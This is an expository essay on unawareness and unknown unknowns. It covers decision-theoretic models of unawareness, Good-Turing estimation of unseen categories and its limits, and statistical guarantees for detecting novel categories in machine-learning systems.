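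Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* shows that being unaware of an event can lead to different choices than assigning it probability zero. A buyer is choosing among three contracts for a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under the first she would bear the cost of the suit, and under the second the seller would. If she is indifferent between them, she may think the suit has no chance of happening. The third contract is like the second, except that she pays the seller extra if there is *no* lawsuit. A buyer who was certain there would be no suit would expect to make that payment, so she would prefer the second contract. If she is indifferent among all three, she is acting as if both the lawsuit and its absence had probability zero, which is impossible because the two probabilities must sum to one. She probably never took in the clauses about the lawsuit. Schipper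 acknowledges that if reading a contract can make her think of the lawsuit, we can learn very little from her choices about what she was unaware of.

Heifetz and colleagues use a similar firm to show how unawareness can make two people willing to trade. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation that would raise the firm's value, while the buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The firm is worth 100 if neither happens. The buyer therefore thinks it is worth at least 100 and the owner thinks it is worth at most 100, so both are happy to trade at that price. In standard theory, two people who reason carefully would not make a purely speculative trade, because each would take the other's willingness as a warning. Here neither is warned off, because neither can think of what the other might know.

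To build any of these models, someone must write down the richest space, so they must already have thought of the driveway or the lawsuit. The models can therefore describe another person's unawareness, or one's own in the past, but nobody can use them to list what they are unaware of now.

### Whether the theorem rules out as much as it seems to

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it rules out standard models. They object that the proof requires the axioms to hold in every state, including states included only to represent somebody's ignorance. Suppose a coin has come up heads and a person does not know it. A model of her ignorance needs a state in which the coin came up tails, even if nobody wants to describe what would happen in that case. Dekel and colleagues themselves suggested a model in which the law that every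 statement is either true or false fails in such states. Fritz and Lederman see no reason why the axioms about unawareness should have to hold there if the laws of logic do not.

They support this with a model of three states, here called r, s and t. Only r represents a situation that the model is meant to describe. At r the person considers both s and t possible, at s she considers only t possible, and at t only s. At r and s she is unaware of every event that contains s but not t, and at t she is unaware of nothing. If E = {r, s}, then U(E) is also {r, s}. Since she considers only s possible at t, she knows there that she is unaware of E, and KU introspection fails. But at r all three axioms hold and she is unaware of E, and necessitation holds everywhere. The third line of the proof required K(U(E)) to be empty, and here it is {t}.

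State t is peculiar because in it the person knows she is unaware of something that she is in fact aware of. Fritz and Lederman reply that t need not depict anything that could happen. The model includes t because she cannot rule it out at r. The reply is fair, but the poorer states in the lattice have the advantage that each can be understood on its own, as a description that leaves out a question.

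Fritz and Lederman then prove an impossibility result of their own, which needs only a single state. It rests on two common assumptions: that anyone aware of the negation of an event is aware of the event, and that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. Suppose a person is aware of an event E. As a set, E is the same as E ∩ Ω, so she is aware of Ω. Since Ω is the negation of ∅, she is also aware of ∅. But ∅ is the same as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so she is aware of every event.

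They escape by rejecting the assumption about "and". The word joins sentences, whereas an event is a set of states. Many different sentences can pick out the same set. "There is a black hole and there is no black hole" and "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" are both true in no state, so both express the empty event. A person can think of that event using the sentence about sheep without having any idea what a black hole is.

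Whether this is convincing depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. The last is a relation to a sentence, so the assumption about "and" is more plausible there, and the standard model may really be unable to represent this kind of awareness. For attention, they doubt even the plausibility axiom, because most people know that the universe contains more than four stars but few are attending to it. Hart's failure was probably one of attention, since he had the concepts of a regulation and a driveway. The doctor in the 1940s may have lacked some of the concepts she needed. The theorem rules out only models in which all its axioms hold in every state, a narrower result than its title suggests.

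### A confident investor

The lattice model uses a definition introduced by the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, in which a person is unaware of E exactly when she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this definition misclassifies people who are confident but wrong. For example, an investor may believe he knows that a firm is profitable when the firm is fraudulently hiding its losses. He does not know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he may have thought about it a great deal.

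Holliday therefore models awareness separately from knowledge. His possibilities can be partial, leaving some questions open, and one possibility *refines* another if it settles more. A person is aware of an event if, for any possibility she has in mind, she can also bring to mind the refinements that settle whether it occurs. When the dog is silent, Watson has in mind only a possibility that leaves open whether the dog barked, and neither of the refinements that settle it. So he is unaware of the distinction between barking and not barking, and also of the distinction between being aware and unaware of it.

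The model avoids the 1998 theorem by weakening the plausibility axiom. Watson can never know that he is unaware of the barking, so "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is true in every possibility. That makes it the same event as "it is raining or it isn't", which he knows. The same consequence counted against the original Watson example. Holliday accepts it, arguing that Watson knows the event only as a triviality and need not have thought of it as a fact about barking. Holliday exempts such cases from the axiom, so the second line of the proof no longer follows.

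Holliday's model of the investor includes a state where the firm is fraudulent and the investor is wrongly sure that it is profitable. The investor is aware of profit and loss, but not of a fraud this sophisticated. If he had thought of it, he might have realized that none of his checks excluded it. In another state he is aware of that kind of fraud and is just as overconfident. His false belief is a high-confidence error about something he can represent, while the fraud is an unmodelled situation only in the first state. In the model, the unmodelled situation can explain the error but does not have to. Holliday suggests that experiments could measure how often false beliefs go with unawareness rather than with bad reasoning or misleading evidence, though he does not propose a design.

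A different repair keeps the standard state space. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, lets P(ω) be empty in some states and stipulates that the person then knows nothing. Necessitation fails in those states, which blocks the last line of the proof. But Rathke also proves that in those states the person is unaware of every event. Such total unawareness is consistent with the axioms, but it doesn't describe Hart or the investor, who knew a great deal and had missed one thing.

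### How beliefs should change when the list grows

Ordinary Bayesian learning strikes possibilities off a list and never adds any. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a rule for additions. Suppose a homeowner thinks that a delay in building would have one of three causes: bad weather (0.6), a shortage of workers (0.3) or a late delivery (0.1). She then learns that a dispute over permits could also cause one, and gives that a probability of 0.2. By their rule, the old possibilities give up probability in proportion to what they had:

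| Cause of delay | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Workers | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Delivery | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Permits | not on the list | 0.20 |

Bad weather is still twice as likely as a shortage of workers. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian updating undoes it. If she later rules out a permit dispute, updating divides the other three probabilities by 0.8 and restores their original values. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice, including one that a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts are under consideration. The rule does not determine the 0.2 she assigns to a permit dispute.

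The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a person going to the cinema wonders whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she first gave each genre a probability of 0.5. She now gives easy language a probability of 0.9, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. Under reverse Bayesianism, it would have stayed at 0.5.

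She already had the evidence about the owner, but it had no bearing on the genre until she thought of the question. This counts against the reply a defender could make, that she took two separate steps, becoming aware of a question and then applying the evidence. The rule seems reasonable when a new possibility has nothing to do with how the old ones compare. But she can judge this only after she thinks of the new possibility, so she cannot decide in advance how far to trust her present ratios.

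### Knowing that something is missing

Under KU introspection, a person cannot know which event she is unaware of, but she can know that there is one. Fritz and Lederman show this with a four-state model. In every state the person is unaware of some event, so she can be certain that she is unaware of something. But for each event she is unaware of, there is a state, possible for all she knows, in which she would be aware of it, so she can never be certain which event it is.

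A person in this position can add a catch-all, "something else", to her list of consequences. Karni and Vierø (2014) give it a probability, which represents how likely she thinks she is to discover a consequence she cannot now imagine, and a utility, although the consequence may not exist. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the idea to decisions over many periods. At each date the list ends with "none of the above", which may cover many undiscovered things or none. She can plan for discovering something new, but cannot specify in the plan what it will be. When she makes a discovery, she may abandon the plan and still think it was right given what she was aware of when she made it.

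The possible future discoveries, and the orders in which they could arrive, soon become too numerous to handle. To keep the model manageable, Vierø adds an axiom under which the agent lumps unknown consequences together. She applies the model to investors who know that an asset may one day pay off in ways they can't yet describe. In the model, the asset's price and the investors' expectations of it fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew.

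The right probability for "something else" remains unknown, as with the chest X-ray program. These theories infer a probability from the person's own choices, so it measures how much she expects to be surprised, which may be far from how much she should expect to be. Statisticians can sometimes do better by using a sample to estimate the total probability of kinds of thing that have not yet appeared. But even a well-founded estimate gives no information about what those things are. Hart could have correctly given "something else goes wrong with the house" a probability of 5% and still not thought to telephone the city.

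## Estimating the probability of what has not been seen

During the Second World War, the German navy's Enigma cipher machine used a three-letter sequence as part of its key. Operators chose the sequence from a book that listed them all in random order, but they chose some entries more often than others. As McAllester and Schapire (2000) recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, someone opening the book was likely to land on an entry that others had used before, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing had a sample of used entries and wanted to estimate the probability that the current one was among them. His colleague I. J. Good published the method with Turing's permission in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953).

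The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds of thing that have not yet appeared in a sample. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the size of the sample and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 failures of its delivery robots and sorted them by cause, and 30 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next failure will have a cause not yet in the log is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This is a chance per failure. If the robots fail once in 10,000 deliveries, a new kind of failure will turn up about once in 333,000.

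Causes seen only once help us estimate how likely a future failure is to have a cause nobody has seen. Suppose we remove each of the 1,000 failures from the log in turn and check whether any of the other 999 has the same cause. Only the 30 one-off failures have no match, so only they would have been new to someone who knew just the other 999. If the failures are independent draws from one source, each removed failure is related to the other 999 just as a future failure would be, so we can estimate the chance of a new cause as 30 in 1,000.

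A kind with probability p appears exactly once in N draws with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1), so on average it contributes p(1 − p)^(N−1) to n₁/N. It contributes the same average amount to the missing mass after N − 1 draws, because a sample of that size misses it with probability (1 − p)^(N−1) and a missed kind adds p. The sums over all kinds are therefore equal, so the average estimate is exactly the average missing mass after N − 1 draws, whatever the probabilities are. One more draw can only reduce the missing mass, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. McAllester and Schapire show that the average excess is at most 1/N, which is a tenth of a percentage point for the robots.

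If causes outside the log have a combined probability of 3%, those in the log total 97%, and the estimates for rare causes are reduced the most. Good's general formula gives the causes that appear exactly r times a combined probability of about (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/N, where nᵣ₊₁ is the number of causes that appear r + 1 times and N is the number of entries in the log. If ten causes appear exactly twice, the 30 causes that appear once have a combined probability of about 2 × 10/1,000, or 2%, although they make up 3% of the log.

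### How far off the estimate can be

Good's result is about the average over many possible samples, but the company has only one log. McAllester and Schapire proved the first guarantee for a single sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ n₁/N + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/N)

This holds for every distribution. With 1,000 failures and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.29, so the company's upper limit is 32%. Limits computed this way hold for at least 95% of samples. With 100,000 failures, the last term would be 0.029.

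McAllester and Luis Ortiz later bounded the error in both directions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) use the estimate in theorems linking facts that appear once in training data to false statements by language models. The 2025 paper uses a version of the two-sided bound with a margin of 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/δ)/N), or about 0.16 for the robots. Typical errors are much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst mean squared error between 0.608/N and 0.617/N, which for 1,000 failures means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The worst case has many more one-off causes than the 30 in the robot example, so the error there is probably smaller still.

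An error of one percentage point hardly matters if the missing mass is 30%, but it makes the estimate useless if the missing mass is one in a million. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) therefore considered relative error, the error as a fraction of the missing mass itself. They proved that no estimator can make it small for every distribution, however large the sample. For each estimator, there is a distribution for which the relative error exceeds a fixed amount with at least a fixed probability at infinitely many sample sizes.

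Their proof uses pairs of kinds, each pair half as probable as the one before. Within a pair, one kind has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters. If a pair has a total probability of 0.001, all the rarer pairs add up to another 0.001, because 0.0005 + 0.00025 + … = 0.001. Suppose a sample contains every more common kind and the first member of this pair, but not the second member or anything rarer. If the second member is the likelier of the two, the missing mass is 0.00075 + 0.001 = 0.00175. If it is the less likely one, the missing mass is 0.00125. Since the same sample can come from either distribution, an estimator must give the same answer for both, and no answer is within 16% of both values. A larger sample would show which member of this pair is likelier, but the same problem would arise with a rarer pair. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the probability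 of such an ambiguous sample is at least 2 in 10,000 at every sample size in their series.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee because that guarantee limits absolute error. The two possible missing masses differ by a factor of 1.4, but they are only 0.0005 apart, well inside the margin that McAllester and Schapire allow. Absolute error is an easy standard to meet when samples are large. For any fixed source, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so even a program that always answered "zero" would have a shrinking absolute error, although its relative error would stay at 100%.

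The impossibility result matters most for rare disasters. If every cause in a long log appears at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, and the log alone may not show whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in ten million. To do better, an engineer has to make assumptions about the distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives conditions under which the relative error of Good-Turing goes to zero. The main one is that the expected number of kinds seen exactly once grows without limit as the sample grows. Words in a language roughly behave this way, since there are always more rare words to find. Mossel and Ohannessian add that knowing the shape of the distribution can also be enough. If the probabilities fall by the same factor from each kind to the next, one can estimate that factor and calculate the rest. But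 a company with a log of robot failures has little way of checking the shape of the distribution over failures it has not seen.

### How many kinds are missing

The missing mass does not determine the number of missing kinds. A missing mass of 3% could be 30 causes, each with a probability of one in a thousand, or 30,000 causes, each with a probability of one in a million. The company could prepare for 30 new causes one by one, but not for 30,000. Good doubted that anyone could usually estimate the total, because there might well be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

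Predicting how many new kinds a further sample will bring is easier. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the classic case. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and George Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

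118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The signs come from a series expansion. If Corbet could expect to catch λ specimens of a species in two years, the chance of missing it the first time and catching it the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). This equals

e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2! + e^(−λ)λ³/3! − …

and the terms, apart from their signs, are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times in the first two years. Summed over all species, these chances are the expected values of the counts in Corbet's table.

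For a new sample t times as large as the old one, the formula multiplies the first count by t, the second by t², the third by t³ and so on. It works well up to t = 1. For six more years of trapping, t is 3, and the fifteenth term alone would be 3¹⁵ × 6, or about 86 million species. Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that errors of opposite sign largely cancel. They proved that the prediction can then be accurate for t up to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of the original sample, and that no method can go further for all distributions. Going from a thousand observations to a million therefore only doubles the range.

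This limit matters for a recent use of the method in AI evaluation. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the smoothed formula to language models to estimate how much they know beyond what they have produced so far, such as how many more theorems. In the experiments, n is 100,000, whose natural logarithm is only about 11.5, and t is 100, so the estimate is for a further sample a hundred times the size of the first. At t = 100, the error bound that Orlitsky and colleagues give for this kind of smoothing is about 0.85, leaving out an unspecified constant, while always predicting half the largest possible number of new items has an error of at most 0.25 on the same scale. A real language model may be easier to extrapolate than the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The estimated share of knowledge already seen also falls as t rises, so it partly reflects the evaluator's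 choice of t.

### Reserving probability for a new kind

A Bayesian can build the possibility of a new kind into the model from the start. Good discusses an older rule by W. E. Johnson for a population with a known number s of species. After N observations, the rule gives a species seen r times the probability (r + k)/(N + ks), where k is a constant. Good objected that s is usually unknown. One way around this is to let s grow without limit while ks stays equal to a constant θ. Each species already seen then has probability r/(N + θ), and all the others together have

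P(new kind) = θ / (N + θ)

The *Dirichlet process* is a standard Bayesian model for a list of categories with no fixed length. Under this model, the probability that the next failure has a new cause is θ/(n + θ), where n is the number of failures seen so far and θ is a parameter that sets how readily new causes appear. With 1,000 failures and θ = 31, that probability is 3%.

The model agrees with Good-Turing because the order of the observations does not matter in it. Every failure in the log therefore has the same chance of being the only one of its kind. The last failure is the only one of its kind if it was new when it arrived, which has probability θ/(N − 1 + θ). The expected value of the Good-Turing estimate, n₁/N, is therefore also θ/(N − 1 + θ), almost the same as the model's probability that the next failure will be of a new kind.

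If θ is fixed in advance, though, the probability depends only on how many failures there have been. Twenty new causes in a row would not raise it. Good made a similar complaint about Johnson's rule, which ignores how many species appear once, twice and so on. The *Pitman-Yor process* responds to discoveries:

P(new kind) = (θ + dK) / (N + θ)

Here K is the number of kinds seen so far, and d is at least 0 and less than 1. With θ = 8, d = 0.2 and 110 causes in the log, the probability is again about 3%, but each new cause raises the numerator by 0.2. Mossel and Ohannessian note that this process suits language, which has many rare words, and that researchers who used it found their calculations closely followed Good-Turing but required much more computation.

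Both processes are more useful than a bare "something else" entry, because data can inform θ and d, and the reserved probability changes in a definite way as observations arrive. These advantages depend on an assumption about the pattern of rare kinds, and the impossibility result shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

### Missing records and missing training examples

Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, applied these methods to databases. They use "unknown unknowns" to mean records that are missing from a database, whereas a blank field in an existing record is a known unknown. This third meaning of the term differs from both unmodelled possibilities and high-confidence errors, because the database has a place for the missing record and a query total carries no confidence score, although the total is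 still wrong with no indication of uncertainty.

Their main example was the number of people who work in the US technology industry. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to name companies and their numbers of employees, and added up the answers. Different workers often named the same company, which gave a count of how many times each company was named. The simplest estimate of the number of companies is the number of different ones named, divided by 1 − n₁/N. If 500 answers named 200 companies and 100 of those appeared once, the estimate would be 200/0.8 = 250, which means 50 companies were never named.

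The sizes of the missing companies are harder to estimate. Assuming they match the average of the companies already named makes the total too high, because workers tend to think of giants like Google first. Chung and colleagues therefore divided the companies into groups by size and made a separate estimate for each group. After 500 answers, which cost around $50, their total was 4.05 million employees. The Pew Research Center's figure, which may also be inexact, was 3.95 million, about 2.5% lower.

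The method did worse when one worker dominated. In a test on the economic output of the 50 states, a single worker supplied nearly all the early answers. Each worker names a state only once, so almost every state appeared just once in the data, and most of the estimates were far too high until other workers had added enough repeats. In simulations where rare items could have any value, every method's estimates were too low. Chung and colleagues advise against using the estimates unless the estimated coverage, 1 − n₁/N, is above 40%. They also tried an upper limit based on McAllester and Schapire's bound and found it very loose.

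*Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (Chung, Upfal and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to training data, treating examples that occur in the test data but not in the training data as the unknown unknowns. The method groups the training examples along one feature and estimates how many examples are missing near each group. It then either gives more weight to the existing examples in the groups with the most missing, or adds synthetic ones. In one illustration, the estimates for three groups are 150, 400 and 50, so their weights are 150/600, 400/600 and 50/600.

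One experiment used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with training sets of black dogs and cats of other colours, much like the white-dog example. Reweighting helped little because the training sets had almost no black cats. Adding synthetic images, made by blending existing ones into blurry composites, improved accuracy more. The researchers also collected 471 records of basketball players' heights and weights and 300 of film budgets and revenues. Synthetic examples improved predictions for the films but made little difference for the players. Chung and colleagues expect the method to work when the missing examples result from a systematic bias and resemble rare examples in the data. It can therefore reduce some high-confidence errors, but it helps little with situations that resemble nothing in the data.

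*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate to deployment by measuring the probability of conditions for which a system has too few examples or none. With Good's formula, the probability that the next robot failure has a cause seen fewer than three times is about (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃)/N. If 30 causes appear once, ten twice and five three times in 1,000 failures, this is 65/1,000, or 6.5%. An engineer could use such a figure to decide when a system should abstain. A "blind spot" here means a shortage of data, though, and a model may do well there or be wrong with high confidence.

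### What the estimate takes for granted

The leave-one-out argument is valid only for independent draws from a fixed source, and logs of AI failures seldom meet that condition. Suppose 500 of the company's 1,000 failures came from one network outage. Counting the outage as a single event leaves 501 failures and 31 one-off causes, so the estimate doubles to about 6%. Testers who look for strange failures in a chatbot, or test a car in unfamiliar traffic, also produce a sample unlike ordinary use. A software update can change the source too, so that the old log no longer describes the current system.

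Good-Turing estimation also requires recognizing a new kind as new. Dietterich's stream classifier cannot do this, since it labels even a leaf as one of its 54 taxa. Researchers who applied Good-Turing to a large sample of its labels might find each label many times and estimate a missing mass of zero, while an entomologist sorting the same catch would get a very different estimate.

Careful observers can disagree about what counts as a kind. The estimate is zero if the company sorts its failures only into "hardware" and "software", and 100% if it treats every failure as unique. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces categories with distance, so that an observation is new if it is far enough from everything in the sample. The leave-one-out argument still works. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves error bounds for estimating a related quantity,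 the chance that the next observation will resemble something seen exactly k times, for any k of at least 1. The bounds hold for any definition of resemblance fixed in advance, but someone still has to choose one that matters for the task.

Finally, the estimate does not measure harm. It would be 3% whether the thirty failures seen only once were paint scratches or collisions. The company could guess that new kinds of failure will be about as harmful as those it has logged only once, but Chung and colleagues' simulations show how such a guess fails when the rarest items can also be the largest.

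## When detection of new categories can be guaranteed

The classifier of 54 stream taxa needs a second program that first picks out leaves and insects outside those taxa. Researchers call an input from a category absent from the training data an *alien*, and an input from one of the training categories *nominal*. Many programs catch some aliens, but it is much harder to guarantee in advance that a program will catch 95% of them, because there are usually no labelled aliens to test it on.

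### Why the usual guarantees do not cover aliens

The standard framework in learning theory is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A learner sees labelled examples drawn at random from some distribution. It must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes PAC learning as reliable generalization to inputs the learner is likely to meet.

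Part of the guarantee can still hold when the distribution changes. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures how much with a ratio ρ, such that any event that isn't too rare in the new distribution must have had at least ρ times that probability in the old one. If ρ is 1/20, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 20%, as it did when the cat-and-dog program moved to a kennel full of white dogs. Leaves, however, had a probability of zero in the classifier's training data, so ρ is zero and the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate.

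*Conformal prediction* assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, only that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Suppose an anomaly detector scores 99 nominal specimens that it was not trained on, giving higher scores to those that resemble the training data less. If the next specimen is also nominal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. An alarm that sounds only for scores above the fifth-highest of the original 99 will therefore sound for 5% of nominal specimens, however poor the detector is.

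This argument does not apply to a leaf, because a leaf is not exchangeable with the 99 insects. Leaves might all score above the threshold or all below it. Conformal methods can also have a classifier output a list of labels that includes the right one 95% of the time, but the list never includes the right label for an alien, because that label is not among the 54 available.

Even for familiar inputs, the guarantee holds only on average. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, used conformal prediction to tell a supervisor how well an AI assistant was likely to perform, for instance at clearing invasive tamarisk trees from a river network. He warned that an 80% guarantee holds over all situations drawn from the training distribution, and that no method can promise 80% for each situation. Exchangeability can also fail even when no new categories appear. Balachandran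 (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data to give a 10% false alarm rate. Across 96 combinations of data and model, the actual rate on nominal test data averaged 19.4%, because those data had drifted from the training data.

### A guarantee from two samples

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to limit missed aliens (inputs from new categories) rather than false alarms. The method requires a clean sample, which contains only nominal inputs, and an unlabelled mixture sample, in which a share α of the inputs are aliens. It also requires the value of α, or at least an upper bound on it.

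An anomaly detector trained on clean data scores everything in both samples. Let F₀(x) be the fraction of nominal inputs with scores of at most x, and let Fₐ(x) and Fₘ(x) be the same fractions for the aliens and the mixture. Since the mixture consists of nominal inputs and aliens,

Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x)

The two samples provide estimates of Fₘ and F₀, so one can solve for the fraction that nobody can observe directly:

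Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)] / α

Suppose α is 0.2, and 90% of the clean sample and 73% of the mixture score at or below some x. Then Fₐ(x) = (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.9)/0.2 = 0.05. An alarm for every score above x would catch 95% of the aliens, even though none has been identified, but it would also go off for 10% of nominal inputs. The algorithm computes Fₐ at every score in the two samples and picks the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed aliens is at most a chosen limit q, because that threshold gives the fewest false alarms.

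The estimates contain sampling error, and Theorem 1 says how much data will keep it under control. Suppose each sample contains n independent draws, where

n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of future aliens. The theorem also assumes that the scores have continuous distributions.

If α, ε and δ are all 0.05, the three factors are about 2.18, 400 and 1,521, so each sample needs about 1.33 million points. If q is also 0.05, samples of this size give 95% confidence of detecting at least 90% of the aliens. If α is 0.2 instead, the last factor falls to 81 and each sample needs only about 71,000 points.

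Rare aliens require larger samples because the formula for Fₐ divides by α, which magnifies every error. If chance had put 74% of the mixture below the threshold instead of 73%, the estimated share of missed aliens would have been 10% instead of 5%. With α at 0.05, the same one-point error would move the estimate by 20 percentage points. The proof uses a standard inequality that limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample can be from the true distribution. To keep the error in Fₐ below ε, both samples must be accurate to within εα/(2 − α), which is about 0.0013 in the first example.

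By the same inequality, about 740 labelled aliens would be enough to estimate Fₐ equally well. If 5% of specimens are aliens, an entomologist could expect to find that many by sorting through 15,000. So on the theorem's figures, the method saves labour only where unlabelled data are very easy to collect, as they might be with an automatic camera.

### How many false alarms the guarantee costs

Much smaller samples were enough when Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm on artificial data with a target detection rate of 95%. With 5% aliens and 10,000 points in each sample, it caught 94.5% of the aliens on average, at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Theorem 1 would have required about 1.55 million points to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. Average detection fell to 71% with 100 points and 1% aliens, where the mixture contains about one alien.

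The theorem sets no limit on false alarms. If a detector's scores were pure noise, the algorithm could still detect 95% of aliens, but only by flagging about 95% of all inputs. The false-alarm rate therefore depends mostly on how well the detector separates aliens from nominal inputs. When Liu and colleagues treated some of the classes in six standard datasets as aliens, the rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. At these rates, an entomologist with a net of 10,000 specimens, 500 of them aliens, would have to check between 342 and 2,556 false alarms, along with about 475 real aliens.

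The range of false alarm rates widened to between 0.06% and 85.05% when Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, reran the experiments with somewhat different datasets and sample sizes. At the upper end, the entomologist would have to check nearly the whole catch, so the classifier would save almost no work. False alarms were also common in the 2018 experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 200 nominal classes and 800 alien ones. Thresholds aimed at catching 98% of the aliens also rejected between 68% and 77% of the nominal photographs.

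### What the guarantee assumes about the aliens

The upper bound on α matters because an error in either direction leads to a badly set threshold. In the example with α at 0.2, an engineer who believed it was 0.25 would calculate that the threshold misses 22% of aliens, and would lower it unnecessarily. One who believed it was 0.15 would calculate a negative share of missed aliens, conclude that the threshold could safely be higher, and raise it until it missed too many. Overestimates keep the guarantee valid, provided aliens tend to score higher than nominal inputs, but they can cause many more false alarms. In the 2022 experiments, overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 24.6 points.

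The two samples alone cannot supply this upper bound on α. A net in which 20% of specimens are aliens could look the same as one in which 30% are, if a third of the aliens in the second net look exactly like listed insects. The same reasoning applies to any larger share, up to 100%. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of clean distributions, no method can compute a useful upper bound on α that is valid whatever the aliens look like. They tested nine ways of estimating α, and several came close when samples were large, but an estimate that is usually close is not a guaranteed upper bound. According to Dietterich, reasonable assumptions allow a guaranteed *lower* bound, but the detection guarantee needs an upper bound, which has to come from an expert's knowledge of the stream or from inspecting part of the catch.

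The second assumption is that future aliens will come from the same distribution as those in the mixture sample, although their share of the data may change. Liu and colleagues accept this for insect surveys but reject it where an adversary chooses the aliens, since a spammer who learned what the detector catches would send something else. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average detection rate across all aliens. An invasive species that accounts for 3% of the aliens could escape every time without the overall rate falling below 95%.

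The method also assumes that the nominal inputs in the mixture are like those in the clean sample. If they have drifted, the algorithm counts some of the drift as aliens. Balachandran proved that without labels, no procedure can always tell drift from aliens. Suppose a detector may raise false alarms for at most 10% of nominal inputs, and 1,000 inputs arrive, of which 50 are aliens that look exactly like the strangest tenth of ordinary nominal inputs. The 950 nominal inputs include 95 of that strange sort, so 145 inputs look strange. But the same 1,000 inputs could all be nominal after a drift, in which case the detector may flag only 100 of them. Since the two cases look the same, the detector can flag at most 100 of the 145 and will catch at most about 69% of the aliens. Balachandran's method, which adjusts the threshold to the incoming data, caught a median of 67% of what a detector with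 a perfectly set threshold would have caught.

Retraining a detector on whatever it flags can make it less accurate. In Balachandran's model, the chance that the next item added to the detector's collection of "aliens" is actually nominal equals a + bρ, where ρ is now the share of the collection that is already nominal. This share settles at a/(1 − b), which is about 20 times the initial error rate a for the measured b of about 0.95. When aliens were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the collection was nominal. Judging each addition against a fixed clean sample, instead of against the collection, kept the nominal share to 11% or less.

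### Whether such aliens are still unknown unknowns

Liu and colleagues open their 2018 paper by equating unknown unknowns with alien data that "can arise without warning". Their theorem, though, requires a sample that already contains the aliens and an upper limit on how many there are. The leaves in the net fit these conditions well. The classifier has no model of them, but its designers know roughly how common they are and haven't sorted them out of the sample.

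The theorem's guarantee covers only aliens that have been encountered but not yet labelled. In 2018 it would not have applied to COVID-19, because no mixture sample could have contained a case. A good anomaly detector might still have flagged the first cases, but nobody could have said with what probability.

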